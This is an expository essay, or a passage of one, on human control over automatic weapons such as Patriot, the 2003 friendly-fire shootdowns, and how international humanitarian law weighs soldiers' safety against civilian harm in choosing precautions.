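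Once a weapon is in automatic mode, people control it mainly through decisions made beforehand. They choose where it stands, which part of the sky it covers, when to switch it to automatic and for how long. They can switch it back when friendly aircraft come near. Engineers and commanders also choose the signature, the combination of speed, course, height and other features that the software treats as a threat. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes such limits as deliberate US practice. The software compares each object with a library of approved targets and holds fire if nothing matches.

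Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because once it is running, operators have few ways to influence how the software conducts an engagement. He attributes this to the engineers' decision to adapt the logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step.

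### Three time budgets

The time to decide depends on how far away a threat is when a sensor first detects it and how fast it is moving. The speeds and distances below are assumed round numbers, not data on particular weapons.

| Threat | Assumed speed | Assumed warning distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 metres per second | 28 km | 93 seconds |
| Faster sea-skimming missile | 700 metres per second | 28 km | 40 seconds |
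| Rocket-propelled grenade | 200 metres per second | 100 metres | 0.5 seconds |
| Small attack drone over open ground | 28 metres per second | 1 km | 36 seconds |
| The same drone from behind trees | 28 metres per second | 200 metres | 7 seconds |

The 28 kilometres in the first two rows is about the distance at which a radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres, because the curvature of the Earth hides it until then. If the software needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and the ship's interceptor needs 20 to reach the missile, the crew has about a minute of the 93 seconds left to decide. Against the faster missile they have 10 seconds, so they can press a button but hardly have time to question what the screen shows.

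A last-ditch gun has much less time. If it can hit only within 1.5 kilometres, it has 5 seconds to stop the slower missile and about 2 to stop the faster one, which is too little time for anyone to usefully approve each burst. The crew can still switch the gun on or hold its fire earlier in the missile's flight, so they can veto the gun's use but not individual shots.

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, too soon for a person to veto the defensive system's response. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. Recognising a grenade takes longer, and the system also needs part of the half-second to work. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system will react to, and the crew has to decide when to turn it on. The crew may want it off when their own infantry are walking beside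 the tank, because fragments from the interception could hit the soldiers.

An operator facing a single drone over open ground has time to look at a camera picture and consider whether the drone belongs to a neighbouring unit. If twelve drones arrive together, the operator has three seconds for each, and if one appears from behind trees, the operator has seven seconds in all. Warning distance matters as much as reflexes. If a better sensor detects the drone at two kilometres instead of one, the operator gets 72 seconds instead of 36, and the soldiers nearby get more time to take cover. In this case the better sensor improves both force protection and human control.

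### Two shootdowns in 2003

A minute is enough for a real decision only if the person has something to base it on. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide. Their main job was to protect ground troops from missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired and killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado that was descending towards its base.

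The Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but that those rules were too weak to stop them from shooting at a friendly aircraft in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached a similar conclusion about the crew and found no negligence.

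The error began when the software classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles covered many models from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter.

The electronic query was also a weaker check than it appears. The software already used the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so a missing answer was not independent evidence that the software was right. The Tornado's transponder, which answers such queries, had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure. The battery also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

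Other units might have provided independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon was choosing its targets.

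The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, which discouraged this crew from using the minute they had. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

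After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. According to Hawley, Patriot units kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

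Other accounts describe a more deliberate shot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024) reports that the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first battery's, and that the command centre authorised the launch. Hawley led the army's later review of the human factors, but he had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so the case suits his argument.

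If Hawley is right about the order, the extra human check failed because the army had put it at the step of making a launcher ready. That step had been a preparation, but under the new procedure it became the decision to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and The Aviationist reports that nobody faced disciplinary action.

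### A very reliable system that was often wrong when it fired

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. They certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the nine killed anyone in the coalition forces. But Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18, so almost one in five of their eleven engagements was a mistake.

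Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Even that very low rate produced two errors for nine genuine targets, because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriots had made the same number of errors, friendly aircraft would have made up about 0.2 percent of the engagements instead of 18 percent. The calculation is rough, since many sorties never came near a battery and crews may have prevented other errors.

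The choice of mode is therefore a large part of human control. The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and changes to software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Giving the crew a veto but no outside information would not have solved those problems.

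An army also cannot rely on a crew to stay alert. When Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, asked for help in 2004, he described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The result resembles automation bias, although the crews in 2003 were also doing what the army had taught them.

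Restoring human control left troops more exposed to missile attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. The rule in effect removed Patriot from the war, and the troops it had been protecting were lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests if events did not follow the script.

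People also make these mistakes when software plays little part. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute in December 2024. One missile hit, and the two aviators ejected and survived. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group.

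CNAS draws a different lesson from the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its commanders were overloaded, and CNAS suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the error. That is plausible, and a ship could use such software while still requiring a person to approve the shot. The software would add to human control by helping an officer tell an airliner from a fighter. Software that fires unless the officer objects reduces that control.

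### Treating delay as a risk

Officials who approve defensive weapons are also under pressure to act quickly. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems signed on 28 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told them to treat delay as an operational risk. He promised that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

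The main instructions appear in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. Officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, and if they do not act within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) describes a corrected copy dated 5 November, under which officials record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

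The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so it does not authorise anyone to fire when they could not before. Those rules already give commanders considerable discretion inside the United States. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance from December 2025, emphasises commanders' discretion to defend their airspace against drones.

Delay is a risk because soldiers on a base may die while a working defence waits for approval. Under the memorandum, commanders must also weigh that risk alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. But the army had used Patriot for 19 years by 2003, and the system worked well against missiles. Tests before the war had produced some errors like those of 2003, according to Hawley, and the army did not act on them. Other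 causes of the 2003 errors were local, such as missing radios, missing codes and flight routes planned without regard to where the batteries stood. An earlier approval is little evidence about such conditions, so much depends on whether officials count busier airspace as a material change. ExecutiveGov reports one sensible safeguard: delivering a system does not count as success until operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

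Such errors can be mundane. In February 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, US border personnel at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a military laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the civil aviation authority, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport the next day.

### From defence to attack

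Governments usually accept automatic defences because these weapons fire at objects, cover a fixed area, act for a short time and have a human supervisor. US policy exempts some of them from senior approval. These reasons apply very well to a gun that protects a base from mortar shells, but less well to some other defences.

Patriot and Aegis can also fire at crewed aircraft. A tank's active protection system moves with the tank, perhaps into a street full of civilians. Automatic mode may stay on for hours even though each engagement takes seconds. Brennan Deveraux, who writes for the US Army War College, argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that automation bias and speed leave the supervising operator a minimal role once the weapon is on. He cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare the arrangement to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the human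 as the body.

Half a second is too short for human supervision, so supervision cannot justify a tank's active protection. A better justification is that an incoming weapon can be recognised by its behaviour. Hardly anything except an attack flies straight at a tank at 200 metres per second, and the crew may die if the defence waits. The Tornado case shows the limit of this reasoning, because the software's criteria for an attack were broad enough to include an aircraft returning to land.

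Most of this does not apply to an autonomous drone that searches for trucks to attack. A truck has people in it, and it may look the same whether it carries shells or vegetables. The drone may search for an hour in places the army cannot clear of civilians, often without a link through which anyone could supervise it. The attacker usually chooses when to strike, so a person rarely has to decide within half a second.

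The US military has treated the two cases differently, and a weapon's surroundings mattered more than whether it was defensive. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. They did field CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that detected submarines by sound and ignored surface ships. CAPTOR waited to attack crewed vessels, but there were no civilian objects around it, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid.

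By the same reasoning, small interceptors that ram attack drones over a trench are fairly easy to accept. Deveraux imagines a swarm of them forming a protective bubble around a unit while an operator supervises on a tablet. If the unit came under attack, the commander could end that supervision so the operator could join the fight. He also imagines the swarm moving ahead of advancing troops, alongside other systems that strike targets on the ground. "Protection" then includes attack as well, and supervision may end just when mistakes are most likely.

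Deveraux expects analysts to make the same argument from speed for offensive weapons as the pace of battle increases. He would accept the argument if trained people set strict limits beforehand and commanders answered for the result. He sees automatic defences as a precedent, because armies already rely on human judgement before activating them. But a reader who accepts his account of how little operators supervise these defences could instead conclude that they need tighter limits. The precedent supports autonomous attack only under conditions that make advance judgement reliable.

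The hardest case is a rocket launcher that has just fired at a base and will be ready to fire again in two minutes. Destroying it protects the soldiers as surely as shooting down its rockets, and firing has revealed it as a target. But it has a crew, it may be in the courtyard of an occupied house, and it may drive away before the strike arrives. The base's guns have to fire at the rockets at once, whereas a person still has some time to check the launcher's surroundings before ordering a strike.

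## What the laws of war say about protecting one's own forces

Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I mainly determine how much a commander must check before striking that launcher, and how far the danger to the base can excuse haste. The United States has not joined the protocol but says it follows Article 57 as customary law, as Geiss (2012) notes in *The Principle of Proportionality*. Neither article mentions the safety of the attacker's own troops, and lawyers disagree about where in the legal analysis to consider it.

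### What the articles require

Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague benefits. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about 20 experts discussed this rule. Most of those who considered the prestige of a successful operation thought it did not count as such an advantage. Laurent Gisel, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), edited the report, which gives the experts' views and not the ICRC's legal position.

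Article 57 adds precautions, which apply even if the expected harm is not excessive.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 57(1) | "Constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military and that the protocol allows them to attack it |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | They take "all feasible precautions" in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it |
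| 57(2)(a)(iii) | They do not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm |
| 57(3) | If they can gain a similar military advantage by attacking any of several military objectives, they choose the one that endangers civilians least |

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that the duty of constant care covers troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. The duty should therefore also apply to a drone that is only looking for a target. The duty to verify targets requires an army to use the most effective means it reasonably has, but not to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. If doubt remains, the army must find out more before it attacks.

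"Means and methods" include the time, place and direction of an attack as well as the weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall into the river rather than on houses. Article 57(3) covers the choice between targets. An attacker who can disrupt the enemy's communications by bombing a telephone exchange in a town or by cutting lines in open country must cut the lines if the military advantage is similar.

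Proportionality therefore sets a limit on civilian harm, and the precautions require the attacker to stay as far below that limit as feasible. Even if a target were important enough to justify eight civilian deaths, an attack expected to kill six civilians could be unlawful because another feasible method would have killed two.

### Whether soldiers must accept risk

Neither article requires soldiers to put themselves in danger. If the safest method for the soldiers would cause excessive civilian harm, their army can use a riskier method, wait for a better moment or give up the attack.

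Some lawyers think soldiers should generally bear this risk because they act for the state and are lawful targets. In their view, danger is part of a soldier's work, and commanders may not shift it onto civilians. Gisel quotes the military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers, who wrote in 1982 that soldiers "must accept some element of risk to themselves" in protecting civilians. NATO and US commanders in Afghanistan adopted a demanding version of this idea in their guidance on "courageous restraint", which required troops to accept casualties to reduce civilian deaths. Other commanders criticised the guidance, and some of the experts in Quebec stressed that it was adopted for policy reasons.

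The case for protecting one's own forces starts from military necessity. After the Second World War, an American tribunal held in the Hostages Case that a belligerent may force the enemy to submit with "the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". States also have duties to their own citizens in uniform. Geiss cites Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who argue that a state fighting terrorists should not endanger its soldiers to spare bystanders, because doing so would mean taking responsibility for a mixture of fighters and civilians that the state did not create.

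*Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War*, the abstract of a talk at the Barcelona institute IBEI, points out that an army cannot minimise both its own losses and civilian losses when reducing one increases the other. The Hostages Case suggests that civilians come first, because it makes the permission to save soldiers' lives "subject to the laws of war", which now include Article 57. But Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so how far civilians have priority depends on what counts as feasible.

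The hardest cases involve soldiers who are already under fire. The experts in Quebec discussed a case in which two snipers among civilians are shooting at four fighters, who expect to kill between one and six civilians if they shoot back. A few said that if returning fire would be disproportionate, the fighters may not do so and must take cover if they can. Others thought soldiers under effective fire could shoot back without a proper assessment if they had no chance to make one.

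The experts disagreed even more about a soldier who can survive only by carrying out a disproportionate attack. Some said the law still forbids the attack, although a criminal court might later accept self-defence as an excuse. Others thought it unrealistic to require a soldier to accept death. A drone crew on another continent could not claim to be defending themselves, although they might be defending the soldiers on the ground.

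### What "feasible" covers

When Britain signed the protocol, it interpreted "feasible" to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner writes that this seemed to let armies put military interests ahead of humanitarian ones. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it reworded its interpretation to cover "humanitarian and military considerations".

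Canada, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands made almost identical declarations, which the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Belgium's version gives military considerations as much weight as humanitarian ones. Algeria's refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time but doesn't mention military considerations.

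None of these declarations mentions soldiers' safety, but it is clearly a military consideration, and the experts in Quebec had no doubt that it was relevant to feasibility. *The obligation to take feasible passive precautions* (Sassòli, 2016) quotes the British military manual, which tells commanders to consider "the risks to his own troops of the various options open to him". The dispute is about how much that risk can excuse.

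Under the Pentagon's 2015 manual on the law of war, a precaution was not feasible, and so not legally required, if a commander determined that it would increase the risk of harm to the commander's own forces or the risk that the mission would fail. A critic writing in Just Security objected that the Pentagon apparently took "feasible" to mean "risk-free".

The rule is simple enough for a commander to apply under pressure, and few people would call a precaution practicable if it would probably get soldiers killed. But the rule excuses commanders from precautions that add any risk at all. Flying lower or sending someone to look more closely nearly always adds some risk, so Article 57 would require very little of crewed forces. The rule also leaves out the humanitarian considerations that Britain added to its declaration.

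The US position was never quite as consistent as that passage suggests. Sassòli quotes another passage of the manual, in which risk to one's own forces is only one of the circumstances that may affect feasibility. The Department of Defense greatly expanded the manual's section on precautions in December 2016, as Just Security reported. In 2023 the department added a section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, and told its personnel to presume that people and objects are protected unless available information indicates they are military objectives.

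In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the military lawyer William Boothby notes that the new text defines "feasible" in the same words as the British declaration. The new text lists the risks to friendly forces and to civilians among the relevant circumstances. Weighing these risks together fits states' declarations better than the 2015 rule does, although the new text doesn't specify how much risk to a soldier is too much.

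### Whether soldiers' survival is a military advantage

If the method that would harm the fewest civilians is not feasible, an army may use another, but the attack is still unlawful if the civilian harm is excessive. Counting soldiers' survival as part of the military advantage under Article 51(5)(b) would have a more serious effect, because an attack that kept soldiers safe could then lawfully kill more civilians.

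Australia and New Zealand declared that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces". Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium said only that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole. The American law professor Michael Schmitt, whom Geiss quotes, thinks the survival of both personnel and equipment belongs in the calculation. The reasoning is that an army that loses people and equipment in an attack is left weaker than if it had destroyed the same target without losses.

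Opponents reply that this would steadily erode the protection of civilians. The German lawyer Stefan Oeter warns that the more technology an army has for keeping its soldiers out of danger, the more civilian harm it will tend to find justified. According to Gisel, most of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual 2.0, on the law of cyber operations, also rejected counting the preservation of one's own forces as a military advantage.

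Between these positions is the view that soldiers' survival counts only when saving them is a direct result of destroying the target. A tank that is about to fire on a platoon is a more valuable target than the same tank driving through a village, because destroying it also saves the platoon. Most of the experts in Quebec accepted this for troops under fire. Many rejected it for planned operations, for two reasons:

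- The army could keep its soldiers just as safe by not attacking, so their safety is not an advantage that the attack brings.
- A commander could manipulate the calculation, because sending more soldiers into danger would increase the number of civilians whom the army could lawfully kill to protect them.

One expert thought soldiers' survival could count in any attack, but made an exception for a case modelled on NATO's high-altitude bombing in 1999. Suppose a target justifies at most five civilian deaths. Flying low would kill five civilians and endanger the pilot, while flying high would kill seven and keep the pilot safe. The expert said the army may not fly high and use the pilot's safety to justify the two extra deaths.

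The experts also discussed a scenario in which an army sends commandos to raid a command post in a civilian building because guided bombs would cause excessive harm. During the raid, the troops discover that the enemy knows they are coming. Several experts said that bombing the building would still be disproportionate, since aborting the raid would protect the troops just as well. No expert disagreed.

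The middle view seems the most convincing for ordinary planned strikes, mainly because it stops commanders from gaining permission to kill more civilians by endangering their own troops. But it is not settled law, and some of the experts who held it would make an exception for Australia and New Zealand, because of their declarations, and for states outside the protocol.

### Three ways to destroy a command post

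A hypothetical example shows how much these readings matter. An enemy command post occupies part of an apartment building and will stay there until evening. An army can destroy the post in three ways, all with the same military value.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths among its own soldiers | Chance of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone strikes at once | 6 | 0 | 10 percent |
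| Soldiers raid the building | 1 | 2 | No drone used |
| A drone watches for three hours, then strikes | 2 | 0 | 30 percent |

Watching for longer saves civilians because the drone's crew can learn which rooms the enemy uses and wait until most of the residents have gone out. A second drone is ready to take over, so the attack on the command post could still go ahead if the enemy shot down the first.

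Suppose first that the command post is important enough to justify eight civilian deaths. All three options are then proportionate, and the choice depends on which precautions are feasible. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies because the options are different methods of attacking one target. The next table shows what each reading of "feasible" would require, with and without the option of a longer watch.

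| How soldiers' safety affects feasibility | If the army can only strike at once or raid | If it can also watch for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | It must raid | It must raid |
| As one factor to weigh | Unclear: the raid would spare five civilians and cost two soldiers | It must watch first or raid |
| Any added risk is an excuse | It may strike at once | It must watch first or raid |

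Hardly anyone defends the reading in the first row, which would require the army to lose two soldiers to save one more civilian than the longer watch would. The other two readings could lead to different answers when the army has to choose between the quick strike and the raid. But they give the same answer once the army can watch for longer, since that spares four civilians without endangering any soldiers. Under the 2015 American wording, the quick strike would become lawful again if there were no second drone, because losing the only one could make the mission fail.

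Now suppose destroying the command post justifies only four civilian deaths. The quick strike is then excessive unless soldiers' survival counts as part of the advantage. Under Schmitt's reading, the army could argue that saving the two soldiers who would have died in the raid justifies at least two more civilian deaths. Geiss's reading rules out this argument because those soldiers would be in danger only if their own army sent them.

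The option of a longer watch weakens the argument even under Schmitt's reading. The quick strike saves two soldiers compared with the raid, but only equipment compared with the longer watch. It cuts the chance of losing the drone from 30 to 10 percent, which saves one fifth of a drone on average, but it kills four more civilians. That is 20 civilian deaths for each drone saved. Schmitt does count equipment, but it is hard to imagine a reasonable commander accepting that exchange for an ordinary drone.

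### When no crew is in danger

Much of the legal argument for attacking quickly from the air used to depend on the danger to the crew, because a pilot who circled over a target for another look gave the enemy another chance to shoot. A commander using an uncrewed aircraft can no longer cite that danger to justify a hasty attack or poor verification. The same legal rule therefore requires more precautions, because taking them puts only the aircraft at risk.

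Quéguiner describes a case from the 1999 Kosovo war. NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to check. The convoy turned out to include civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the remaining attacks. The slower aircraft probably put its crew in more danger. Today a drone could make that check, and could do so before the first attack.

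Another commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series supports part of this argument. It notes that the meaning of "feasible" has evolved along with new ways of gathering information and combining data. This suggests that verification has become more feasible when an army can collect the information without risking anyone's life. Courts and governments have not worked out how much more an army must do in that case.

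The argument applies to Uruzgan and Kabul, where the drone crews' own safety could not excuse poor verification. Errors of judgement contributed to such strikes, but the 2023 manual presents measures against cognitive bias, such as training and appointing people to challenge a conclusion, as going beyond what the law requires. Boothby replies that if armies know that bias leads to mistaken targets and that these measures reduce it, the duty to take feasible precautions includes them. A crew in Nevada that can watch for hours without danger would usually have time for someone to argue the opposite case.

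Remote weapons can also make it feasible to stop an attack at a later stage. Quéguiner recounts that in 1999 a NATO pilot launched a weapon at a radar, then noticed a church next to the radar and steered the weapon into the woods. In remarks published by the IIHL (2021), an institute of humanitarian law in Sanremo, a speaker said that the duty to take precautions usually lasts until the attack, and sometimes continues during it, for people with the authority and practical ability to act.

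A pilot who has lost the link to a drone no longer has that ability. But the army knew beforehand that the link might fail, and its choice of weapon was a choice of means under Article 57(2)(a)(ii). If the army had another suitable drone with a more reliable link and expected civilians near the target, it would need a good reason not to use that drone.

#### Why the duty does not always grow

An army may also need to act quickly to protect soldiers outside the crew. If the command post in the example were directing fire at a platoon, the army could lose more soldiers during a three-hour watch than in the raid. Destroying the post would also bring a greater military advantage, so the ceiling on civilian deaths might rise from four to six or more. The 2023 manual gives an immediate response for troops in contact with the enemy as an example of a military consideration that limits which precautions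 are feasible.

Even then, the soldiers' danger does not suspend the rules. The experts in Quebec said that anyone providing supporting fire must still assess proportionality. A claim that troops are in danger also has to be true at the time of the strike. When the convoy in Uruzgan was struck, it was driving away from the troops the strike was supposed to protect.

The teams that fly small drones near the front are exposed too. Three more hours of watching may give the enemy three more hours to find them, so their safety can limit what is feasible, unlike that of a crew in Nevada. An army can reduce this risk by letting the teams work from further away, but until it does, the argument from uncrewed aircraft applies only partly to them.

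Drones may also be scarce. A unit with one surveillance drone may need it to watch over its own soldiers, and Algeria's declaration expressly refers to the means available at the time. A drone's price is a much weaker excuse on its own, especially if the army routinely uses up similar drones on less important targets.

Finally, Quéguiner finds no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even for states that can afford them, but says states that already have such weapons must use them when practicable. Australia's 1994 manual, by contrast, left commanders free to choose conventional bombs over precision weapons, as long as they followed the basic principles of the law.

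Others object that richer armies would have to meet a stricter standard than their enemies, although the law is supposed to treat both sides equally. The reply is that the rule is the same for both sides, and that civilians would be poorly protected if a well-equipped army could be careless because its enemy had worse equipment. Another worry is that armies would avoid buying precise weapons to escape the duty to use them. Quéguiner thinks this unlikely, since armies want precision mainly for military reasons. They probably want drones that can watch for hours for military reasons too, but have less military reason to buy features that only protect civilians, such as a reliable way to call off an attack after launch.

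### Whether the law already requires human control

Longer observation reduces civilian deaths only if a person or machine draws the right conclusions from it. The ICRC argues that the words "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 mean people. It holds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about the particular context (quoted in Jensen, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2020). On this view, any AI system used in an attack must enable combatants to make those judgements. Germany and Greece have also said that the law requires some degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets.

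The duty to cancel an attack supports this view. Quéguiner considers it a personal obligation of every member of the armed forces, whatever their orders. He gives the example of a tank driver who is ordered to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least ask for confirmation of the order or hold fire until the civilians leave, and cannot assume that the planners have already taken them into account. If software replaces the driver, nobody at the scene performs that duty unless the software can recognise such a change and stop.

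Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, reads the same article differently. He thinks it requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. If a machine could verify targets and avoid civilian harm better than people do, he sees no legal reason to prefer people. He wants the standard to be the best possible application of the law, not the best "humanly possible".

Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control is a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki goes further, arguing that the law assumes human decision-makers only because of its history.

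Jensen also discusses the origin of the phrase "those who plan or decide". Delegates at the conference that drafted the protocol in the 1970s disagreed about whether it put too much responsibility on junior officers. Switzerland wanted it to apply only to high commands, but most delegations wanted one rule that covered every situation, including close combat. The debate shows that the drafters wanted the duty to apply even to low-ranking people who have to decide during the fighting. Because the delegates were arguing about rank and not about machines, their debate doesn't settle whether software may make the decision.

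Jensen accepts that the phrase covers the people who order an autonomous weapon into battle. On both views, a commander must therefore decide before launching one whether it can attack lawfully in that place. They disagree about what may happen after the launch. The ICRC wants people to make the judgements the attack requires, while Jensen would allow software to make them if the results were good enough.

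Those results are much easier to measure for some rules than for others. An army can test whether software distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones by showing it thousands of pictures and counting its mistakes. It cannot test proportionality this way, because nobody has a list of correct answers. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, says that the software would have to learn from precise labels that the law can hardly provide, because its terms are deliberately vague. Testers could compare the software's answers with those of experienced commanders, but human judgement would then be the standard for good results.

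Good faith raises a similar difficulty. Under the American manual, a decision-maker must honestly believe that the target is military. Software does not hold such beliefs, at least not in any sense that the law recognises. For automated responses to very fast threats, Boothby provisionally applies the duty to the people who procure, test, install, activate and monitor the systems, and to those who command the operations. This works best when those people can foresee what the weapon will encounter. A test engineer can honestly believe that a defensive gun will recognise an incoming rocket, but it is much harder to hold an honest belief about which truck a drone will find in an hour and who will be standing next to it.

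Existing law therefore requires people to make some judgements before any attack, but it does not settle whether a person must choose each target. As Jensen noted in 2020, states had not agreed on such a requirement. Britain, for example, preferred to consider human control over a weapon's whole life cycle and thought direct human involvement in every detail might not be practical or desirable.

Despite this disagreement, an army needs evidence that its weapon will meet the rules where it plans to use it, even if only results count. The reported attack by unsupervised drones near Bakhmut would be hard to defend on both Jensen's reading and the ICRC's unless someone had good reason to believe that there were no civilians in the area or that the software would spare them.

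## Who should bear the risk, soldiers or civilians

The law requires feasible precautions but does not settle how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians, and philosophers disagree about it. Their best-known dispute concerns a doctrine for fighting terrorists that the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin published in 2005. The dispute became heated after the Gaza war of 2008–2009.

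### Soldiers before foreign civilians

Kasher and Yadlin rank the people whose lives a state must protect. According to Bohrer and Osiel's summary in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (2013), the state's own civilians and anyone else in territory it effectively controls come first, its soldiers second, and foreign civilians outside its control last.

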